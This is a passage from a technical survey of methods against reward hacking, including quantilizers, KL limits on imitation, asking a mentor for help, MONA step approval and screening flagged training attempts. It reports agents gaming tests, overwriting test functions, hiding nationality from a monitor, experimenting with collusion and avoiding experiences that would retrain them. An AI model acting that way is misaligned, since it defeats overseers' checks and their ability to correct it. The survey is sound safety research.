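The score improves with every reduction in q, while the true return rises slightly and then collapses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilizers because accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

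Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on harm earns a higher expected score. The cap means no plan can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, and a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as this limit allows.

A plan that the person would never choose keeps a probability of zero, and the agent may seldom use one that the person would rarely choose. If a person would play AlphaGo's move 37 once in 10,000 games, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would play it at most once in 100, even if the move were certain to win.

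### Where the limit on harm stops helping

According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose harm follows only from two particular steps taken together, and the person independently takes each one 1% of the time. The person then causes harm once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that applies a q of 0.1 to each step separately can take each one 10% of the time and cause harm once in 100 attempts. That is a hundredfold increase, although each step became only ten times as likely. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would restore the tenfold limit, but the agent would have to evaluate every sequence in advance.

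Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions have very good or very bad consequences. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out why. He splits the true return into the score and an unstated part that the designer left out. He assumes that the unstated part averages at least −k when the person acts, and that it is never greater than c for any action. The quantilizer's average true return is then at least

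$$E_Q[score] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

If k is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the return can fall short of the score by at most 0.1 when c is zero, meaning that the score left out only harms. When c is 1, it can fall short by up to 99.1. This is because the hidden harms of the person's actions may be large but cancelled out by hidden benefits, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If neither the hidden harms nor the hidden benefits have an upper limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

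Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, a car earned points for being far to the right rather than for reaching the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward rather than for moving. In Video Pinball, the agent could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked all three scores and did worse than the quantilizers.

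The quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did substantially better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. One likely reason for the worse results is a shortage of examples, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. The theorem assumes the agent has the person's exact distribution, which no finite set of recordings can provide.

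The idea can also work without a human distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the agent sees a false reward in some states and picks its target at random from the states that seem rewarding enough. If a tenth of those states are corrupt and give no real reward, the agent still gets, on average, at least nine tenths of the reward it was aiming for. The guarantee is weak because the agent usually spends only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

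### When the reference policy is only a copy

Developers rarely know how likely the trusted person is to take each action, so they train a model to imitate the person and then limit the agent's KL divergence from that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person.

Suppose the person never takes an exploit, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability. The person's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitator looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does. An agent that takes the exploit every time has a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator.

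Training an imitator mainly penalises it for giving a low probability to things the person did. It penalises the imitator much less for giving a small probability, instead of zero, to things the person would never do. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them more likely.

### Why unfamiliar situations loosen the limit

Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator makes this mistake most often in unfamiliar situations, where it can't reliably predict what the person would do. Their proof uses an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observed behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones.

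Take any program that describes the person, and an event that has never happened before. A second program can behave identically until the event occurs and then pursue the highest score. Nothing the person has done so far distinguishes the two, so the second program loses weight only for being longer. The extra length in bits is at most

$$\Delta = K(event) + K(score) + K(target) + d$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. The target is a number that combines the score the agent aims for with the probability of the history so far, and d is a small constant for the remaining code.

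The imitator therefore gives the score-seeking behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can switch to that behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, this is about 13.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The limit stays the same however long the agent then pursues the score, even though the person would never do so.

More training data helps only slightly, by making simple unprecedented events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

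For the danger to arise, near-maximal scores must also require harmful behaviour, and the agent must be clever enough to discover it. No real system can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues respond that it represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so better imitators may come to share its weakness.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would not help either. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on that distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the score, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the person.

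### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in practice by training a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation. Another copy of Mixtral played the student. The teacher earned between 0 and 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and they gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They had first tried the usual penalty per word fragment, but once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty.

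The teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral and scored 0.5 points. With a budget of 20, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget at the start. Once the replies were empty, Mixtral predicted more empty replies, so continuing used very little of the budget.

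An agent with a divergence of 10 nats can do something in nearly every conversation that the reference policy does in only about one in e¹⁰, or 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept responding to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not check the training data.

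Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the one with a budget of 10 in 84.7% of cases, and to the one with a budget of 20 in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per word fragment was lower, but the teacher with a budget of 10 gave empty replies about as often as before, and the teacher with a budget of 20 gave them more often. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per fragment could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

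The experiment confirms that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour with little penalty. The theory implies a general danger only if high-scoring behaviour is also usually simple, and the experiment doesn't confirm that.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible account of the person. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. Here is an example with three accounts.

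| Action | Account A | Account B | Account C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine route | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Odd good route | 10% | 20% | 10% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Exploit | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary imitator averages the accounts and so gives the exploit a probability of 1.7%, which an agent can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives the exploit zero probability, which rules it out under any KL budget.

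If the true account μ is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator ν never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. It follows that

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu) \ge D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

for every policy π, so an agent that stays within a budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the person. Developers can make it as likely as they wish that the true account stays in the plausible set, by keeping more accounts in it. A larger set contains more disagreement, however, and so the agent asks for help more often.

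The agent asks for help less often over time. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an unlimited future. The probability could, for instance, fall as slowly as 1/√t at step t. The agent would then ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking completely.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a usable approximation of this imitator. Several models that vote might come close, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that approach where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that their method could limit superhuman ability, and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic. As the example shows, the method allows an unusual but good route only if every plausible account includes it.

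### Measuring closeness by the situations an agent reaches

The silent teacher made a few unlikely choices early on and then behaved as Mixtral would in the unusual situation those choices had created. *Correlated Proxies* suggests measuring which situations a policy reaches. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average return is the sum of each reward multiplied by this share, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, even if nobody knows what that reward is.

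Suppose a driver takes a tunnel at the first junction in 1% of trips, and an agent takes it every time. Both then drive identically for another 999 steps. The agent's choices differ from the driver's at a single step, for a KL divergence of 4.6, or 0.0046 per step. But the agent spends practically all its time in a place where the driver spends about 1%. *Correlated Proxies* measures this difference with the chi-squared divergence,

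$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_{ref}(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{ref}(s,a)} - 1\right)^2$$

which comes to about 99 here. It would be about 9,999 if the driver took the tunnel once in 10,000 trips, while the KL divergence at the junction would only double to 9.2.

The method assumes that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r while the reference policy is acting. In traffic, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys when people drive in the ordinary way. If gains over the reference policy are in standard deviations, then

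$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{score gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

The second term accounts for the part of the score that is unrelated to the true reward. An agent can inflate that part only by moving away from the situations the reference policy usually encounters. With a correlation of 0.8, a score gain of 1.6 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 0.5. At the same correlation but with a χ² of 99, the score would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, a weaker correlation requires stronger regularization towards the reference policy.

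*Correlated Proxies* tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training a language model on human feedback. In all four, limits on situations led to a higher true reward than limits on actions. In some tasks, the researchers struggled to find any limit on actions that prevented reward hacking and still let the agent improve much on the reference policy.

A χ² limit would probably have ruled out the silent teacher. A KL divergence of 10 nats over whole transcripts implies a χ² of at least e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000. But if the reference policy imitates the person, its mistakes about them also affect χ². Developers also have to estimate a correlation with a reward they can't observe. And χ² is infinite for any policy that visits a state the reference policy never visits, so the guarantee doesn't cover a strategy that depends on reaching new states, however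 good it is.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent with no trusted policy to copy can still ask someone what to do. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with a case where trial and error cannot work. In one possible world, the first of two buttons gives a reward of 1 every time, and the second puts the agent permanently in a state with no reward, called a trap. In another, the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap. Most theorems about learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent gets a fresh start after each episode.

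Kosoy's agent can instead hand a decision to a mentor, then watch what the mentor does and what happens. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take a best action with at least some small probability ε in every state.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's habits. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it lets the mentor decide.

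As the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the agent plans further ahead, its average loss relative to the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of decisions it hands over grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead therefore has a limit on its loss one-tenth as large, but hands over about ten times as many decisions.

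This agent can greatly outperform its mentor. If every action is safe, even a mentor who acts at random meets the two conditions, and the agent still learns the best action. The mentor only has to try the best action now and then. A mentor who tries it 1% of the time instead of 10% can raise the limit on the number of questions by a factor of up to 5.6.

But if the mentor would never try an action, the agent will never take it while the true hypothesis remains on its list. The theorem assumes that the best result requires no such action. Professional Go players would not have met this condition as mentors, because they would not have tried the variations that AlphaGo Zero later preferred.

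### How often a safe agent has to ask

Kosoy's proof covers a finite number of states, but an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes instead that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, taking it in another adds at most a constant times the distance between the two situations to the risk of catastrophe.

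This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the safe action follows no pattern from one section to the next.

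Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest. A wrong guess adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps, and also whenever it plans an action that the mentor has not already chosen, when asked, in a similar enough situation. Matching the mentor keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. Over time, the total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the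 agent asks.

They approach it very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10, or 72% of steps. These are upper limits, and an agent in a forgiving environment might ask far less often.

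A rule requiring the agent to ask about unfamiliar situations would probably have brought the overseer back when the bird in *Road Runner* began dying in the corner of the screen. It would help less at the off-limits circus tent, unless the description of the situation included the fact that made entering forbidden.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent gets one unbroken attempt in an environment with irreversible actions and unlimited states. Its average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and it asks the mentor for help less and less often. The result covers many more situations than Kosoy's theorem but guarantees less, because the agent only has to match the mentor. Finding a strategy that the mentor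 would never try doesn't count toward the guarantee, so the agent has no reason to look for one. If the mentor is unsafe, the guarantee is worth little, and the 2024 paper suggests that people should perhaps avoid an application if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Whether norms are easier to specify than values

None of these methods requires a full account of human values. Cohen and colleagues need demonstrators who avoid particular bad outcomes, and Kosoy needs a mentor who avoids traps. Filtering by accepted norms is attractive mainly because a norm usually rules something out, so nobody has to rank every possible outcome. People who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree that a guest shouldn't read the host's letters. People also reveal norms through their behaviour, including some they would struggle to write down. Kosoy similarly favours putting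 a human in the loop because what people know is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

The opposing view is that norms only move the difficulty. *Correlated Proxies* makes this objection to safety constraints, which replace the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing constraints and their weights. Norms also need exceptions. A rule against breaking into houses has to allow for a fire with a child inside, and deciding which emergencies count requires the values that the rule was supposed to replace. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its errors. Norms also developed around what people can do, so they may not cover an action that no person has ever been able to take.

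Carey's theorem bears on this disagreement because its guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. If the score leaves out only harms, a record of people behaving acceptably is enough for a guarantee, and nobody has to explain why they behaved that way, but the same record guarantees very little if the score also leaves out large benefits. Norms are therefore probably the easier thing to specify for a narrow task with a fairly good score, such as booking a business trip. Their advantage is much smaller when the agent has to decide what is worth doing or meets a situation that no norm covers.

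### An agent that avoids experiences that would change it

People can restrict an agent's exploration, but an agent might also restrict its own. Training changes a policy through the experiences the agent collects, so an agent that understood this could avoid experiences that would change its aims. Suppose a delivery agent cares about speed, but driving more gently would earn rewards that teach it to care about comfort. Given its current aims, the agent has two reasons not to drive gently: it would slow this delivery, and the resulting training would slow later ones. If the agent never tries driving gently, training can't reinforce that behavior.

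A limit on KL divergence hardly discourages an agent from dropping a rare behaviour. If the reference policy drives gently 5% of the time, an agent that never does so has a divergence of only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, at each choice, while one that always drives gently has a divergence of ln 20, or about 3. To an observer, the missing behaviour would look like habit or caution.

Agents that ask for help have the same weakness if they decide for themselves when they are uncertain, because they can avoid asking the questions whose answers would change them. The 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues is less vulnerable because the agent asks some of its questions at random, at a rate fixed in advance. But the agent's actions can still affect which situations it is in when it asks those questions.

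An agent that can modify itself or build other agents might also drop the filter. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its own restraint. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to an unrestrained maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That depends on whose behaviour the distribution records, since software engineers routinely write programs that maximise a score.

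## Approving each step before its outcome is known

An agent that has to stay close to a trusted person's behaviour can rarely take a step that person would never take. Approving each step is less restrictive, because overseers can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of.

Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final result leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so an agent can find shortcuts that nobody intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", that removes the incentive for many of these shortcuts. The method trains the agent to pursue only immediate reward, and an overseer considers each step's likely later effects when deciding whether to approve it.

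### How MONA changes the objective

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that pay off only in combination. Ordinary training can teach an agent multi-step hacks because it passes later rewards back to the earlier steps that made them possible. MONA doesn't pass them back. At step i, the two methods look for the action that maximises

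$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + E\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right]$$
$$\text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here r_i is the reward for step i and γ is the discount factor. In MONA, the reward for a step consists of an immediate reward, r^I, and an approval, r^A, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later.

Suppose an agent has two steps to reduce a factory's metered energy use. It can replace an old motor and then run the new one, which saves energy as intended. Or it can reroute a cable, which makes little sense to the overseer, and then move the machines to a circuit that the meter doesn't cover. The agent receives the same reward at each step either way, and γ is 1.

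| First step | Reward for first step | Reward for second step | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the motor | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Reroute the cable | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours rerouting the cable, while MONA favours replacing the motor because the 9 points never count towards the first step. This works even if the overseer doesn't discover the trick with the meter, as long as rerouting the cable looks less useful than replacing the motor.

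MONA is a borderline case of an exploration filter. The agent receives the overseer's judgment as a reward, which doesn't block any actions, so it can still reroute the cable during training. But under MONA, the agent learns only those multi-step plans whose steps a person finds sensible in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA improves safety mainly by changing what training rewards, and less by steering exploration. To check this, they started training in a small grid world with an agent that always hacked the reward. This agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent that started from scratch.

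### Three tasks with a multi-step exploit

In the first task, the agent (the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, so the agent could raise that reward by writing easy tests. The researchers told the agent that it was a "bad programmer", because otherwise it would have had little left to learn.

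After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent was consistently exploiting this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high training reward but did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but did much better on the held-back tests.

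In the second task, the same model judged invented loan applications. It summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

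With ordinary training, the agent scored almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the wording of the summary, and the monitor almost never flagged it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

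The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent with ordinary training still concealed it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Changing one fact and comparing the decisions exposed the problem, which the summaries alone gave little reason to suspect.

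The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The training reward gives 1 point per box, while the intended reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. Both rewards subtract 0.01 points per move. Pushing in one box in 10 moves therefore scores 0.9 on both rewards. A hack that takes 20 moves scores 1.8 on the training reward and −0.2 on the intended reward.

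In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used data released by Farquhar and colleagues to calculate how often each agent hacked this task. The agent with ordinary training hacked it 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

These clear results come from tasks that the researchers designed to make ordinary training go wrong. In a fourth task, agents could have colluded across a series of auctions to keep prices low. The agents with ordinary training experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and few real overseers could match that. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the short-sighted agent performed the task less reliably.

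### What an agent can still do in one step

If someone else has already rerouted the factory's cable, moving the machines to the unmetered circuit takes one step and earns 9 points immediately, so a MONA agent could learn to do it. Farquhar and colleagues saw a single-step hack in the programming task, where the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs made this a poor strategy. Flattering a user can also be a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent.

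The researchers prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by making a step look more useful than it is.

They still expect single-step hacks to be easier to notice. An agent has fewer ways to interfere with its own evaluation in a single step, whereas it can use the early steps of a long plan to reach situations that no person has seen. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in a blog post also titled *MONA*, add that developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage any one of them does. This is a practical argument rather than a proof, and developers might have to make the steps inconveniently small for a very capable agent.

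MONA also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. Each step of a hack may happen to look best to the overseer at the time. An agent may also act on long-term aims it acquired in some other way, even though this training doesn't reward that.

Developers can compromise by crediting each action with rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, this tended to make agents better at the task but also more likely to hack it. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead without hacking. Outside a toy task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so developers would have to make a cautious guess.

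### Good plans that overseers cannot foresee

If rerouting the cable really did save energy in a way that no engineer expected, and the rewards stayed the same, an agent trained with MONA would reject the better plan for the same reason that it rejected the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA because its foresight surprised people.

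Their reply is that MONA can still exceed human performance. Suppose the approval for a step equals the return that an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. MONA then picks the step with the highest combined value, and the expert's own choice is among the options, so

$$V_{MONA}(s) \ge V_{expert}(s)$$

in every state s. If the expert's usual step leads to a return of 6, and another step would lead to 8 with the expert taking over, the agent learns the second. It can do better still by making similar improvements at later steps. With perfect foresight in the approval, MONA would find the best possible policy. But a step that only pays off after a follow-up the expert would never find still gets a low value.

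An agent may also be able to explain a new idea well enough for the overseer to approve it, or carry out familiar ideas faster and on a larger scale than people can. Explanations widen the range of plans the agent can learn, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also make single-step hacks more likely, since the agent can learn to be persuasive instead of right.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a critique of the same basic idea, Byrnes (2023) thinks that this kind of supervision could limit a powerful AI so much that it would achieve nothing significant. One reason is that the overseer lacks the agent's knowledge of the project. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it treats its steel at. To reward this step correctly, the overseer has to distinguish it from perhaps a million similar proposals that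 would not advance the design. That could require redoing much of the agent's work.

Steps that gather information are particularly hard for an overseer to judge. An agent may propose buying a document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule, but the overseer can't tell whether it is really unsure. Approval therefore rewards the agent for asking questions that look useful to the overseer, which may not be the ones it needs answered.

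Byrnes agrees that the method stops training from gradually reinforcing a harmful real-world strategy that nobody has noticed. He also accepts that such a strategy is much more dangerous than making proposals look better than they are. But he warns that his estimate of the method's downside depends on his assumptions about future AI and may not apply to systems like language models.

In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic about everyday tasks. An overseer might wrongly approve of an agent clicking on a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table. At the next step, the overseer can approve of going back, so the agent wastes a click but still makes the booking. This works when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, which is less true of mistakes in designing an aircraft.

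Another commenter asked whether the overseer could simply choose the actions itself. The researchers answered that training improved the MONA agents beyond their starting ability at the intended goal in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the overseer and the agent were the same kind of model. But the agents also received some rewards from other sources, such as whether a program passed its tests. None of the three tasks had a better solution that overseers could not foresee, so the experiments don't measure what MONA loses by ruling such solutions out.

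### When approval depends on results

Letting the overseer see how steps turn out could keep it from rejecting good but puzzling ones, but it can also bring back reward hacking, even when the agent still trains on one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A separate model, which did not learn during the experiment, read each summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to word its summaries so that this model took nationality into account.

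They describe a range of ways to produce approval, listed here from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| What the approval depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer's prediction of finishing the task personally | The overseer may be unable to follow up a good step |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be to the agent | The overseer may not appreciate a good step |
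| A prediction from a more powerful source, such as a prediction market | The source may foresee a successful exploit and rate it highly |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any exploit that also works in the simulator |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary training again |

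Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases. Shah suggests a small exception for agents that operate computers, in which the overseer could see the screen immediately after each action. This would prevent many simple mistakes without revealing how the whole plan turned out.

Real overseers will often be trained models, so outcomes still influence approval indirectly, through their training data. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers trained on recorded attempts. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

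Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack anything. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath also ran most versions only once. With more training, the agents might have learned the task or started hacking it.

### Whether current systems need it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still find and fix most reward hacking, and they commented on the post that little serious reward hacking was going on. By September 2026, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) was reporting that modern AI agents often cheat, including by writing fixed answers to automated tests or tampering with the tests. This strengthens the case for some countermeasure, but not necessarily for MONA, because MONA would help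 mainly where cheating takes preparation, and an agent can often write a fixed answer in a single step.

Some current training already resembles MONA. For instance, when people rate a chatbot's replies one at a time, the ratings don't depend on what happens later. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that this limits how much such training encourages models to seek power over the long term. Training on tasks with checkable answers has kept some similar limits, but he warns that developers may abandon them as they trade safety for capability.

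## Leaving flagged attempts out of training

Unlike step approval, screening happens after the agent finishes an attempt. A detector checks the attempt for reward hacking, and developers leave flagged attempts out of training. They can also use the same detector to penalize flagged attempts. Comparing the two methods on one task shows how the effects of filtering and penalizing differ, since the agent, problems and detector can stay the same.

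### Training on groups of attempts

Many language models learn by comparison, as in the chess experiments with temporary masks. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and training compares the reward r_i for each attempt with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. One solves it, one fails, and two are hacks that pass the tests without solving it. The detector flags only one of the hacks. The failure gets a reward of 0 and the others get 1, except that a penalty lowers the flagged hack's reward to −1. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is from the group average.

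| Attempt | No detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.33 |
| Failure | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| Flagged hack | +0.25 | −1.25 | left out |
| Unflagged hack | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.33 |

The penalty lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.25, which leaves the unflagged hack 0.75 above it. Screening removes the flagged hack, and the average of the other three is 0.67, so the unflagged hack is 0.33 above it. Both methods therefore reinforce the missed hack more strongly than training with no detector does. Many versions of this training method also divide by the group's standard deviation, which narrows the gap between the penalty and screening to 0.90 against 0.71.

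The effect on hacking depends on how similar the two hacks are. If they are nearly identical, their effects add up, so the penalty discourages hacking overall (0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5), while screening still slightly encourages it (+0.33). But if the model can learn to tell them apart, the penalty trains it much more strongly than screening does to prefer the undetected hack. The two hacks are 2 points apart under the penalty, whereas under screening the flagged hack has no effect.

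Penalizing hacks can also reinforce failed attempts. If the detector had caught both hacks, the rewards would be 1, 0, −1 and −1, and the failed attempt's reward of 0 would be 0.25 above the average.

### A small model that replaced its tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extends an experiment the three researchers published in December 2025. In the earlier experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being in the right format.

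The instructions named the function that would run the tests. If the model's program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. The researchers did not tell the model about this loophole or encourage it to cheat. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it hacked 79% of new problems and solved another 14% correctly but replaced the tests anyway.

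The researchers tried five detectors. The first checked each program against the real tests and was always right. The next two added random errors to those verdicts, so that one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The fifth was a judge, another language model that read the answers. The researchers ran each combination of detector and method three times.

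With the perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. They had expected screening to remove hacking completely, but the detector did not flag correct programs that also replaced the tests, so the model replaced tests more and more often, and some hacking came with it.

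The difference was larger with imperfect detectors. With the probe, none of the three penalty runs ended in hacking, but one screening run did. With the judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

Screening preserved ability better than penalties did. With equally accurate detectors, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. The researchers think this is because a penalty applies to the whole answer, so when the detector flags an honest program by mistake, the model learns to avoid the good code in it. Penalties in games can similarly suppress an action in situations where it is valid.

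Each method also failed in its own way. In one penalty run with the 90% detector, the penalty took away the 3 points for passing the tests. A hack then earned an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

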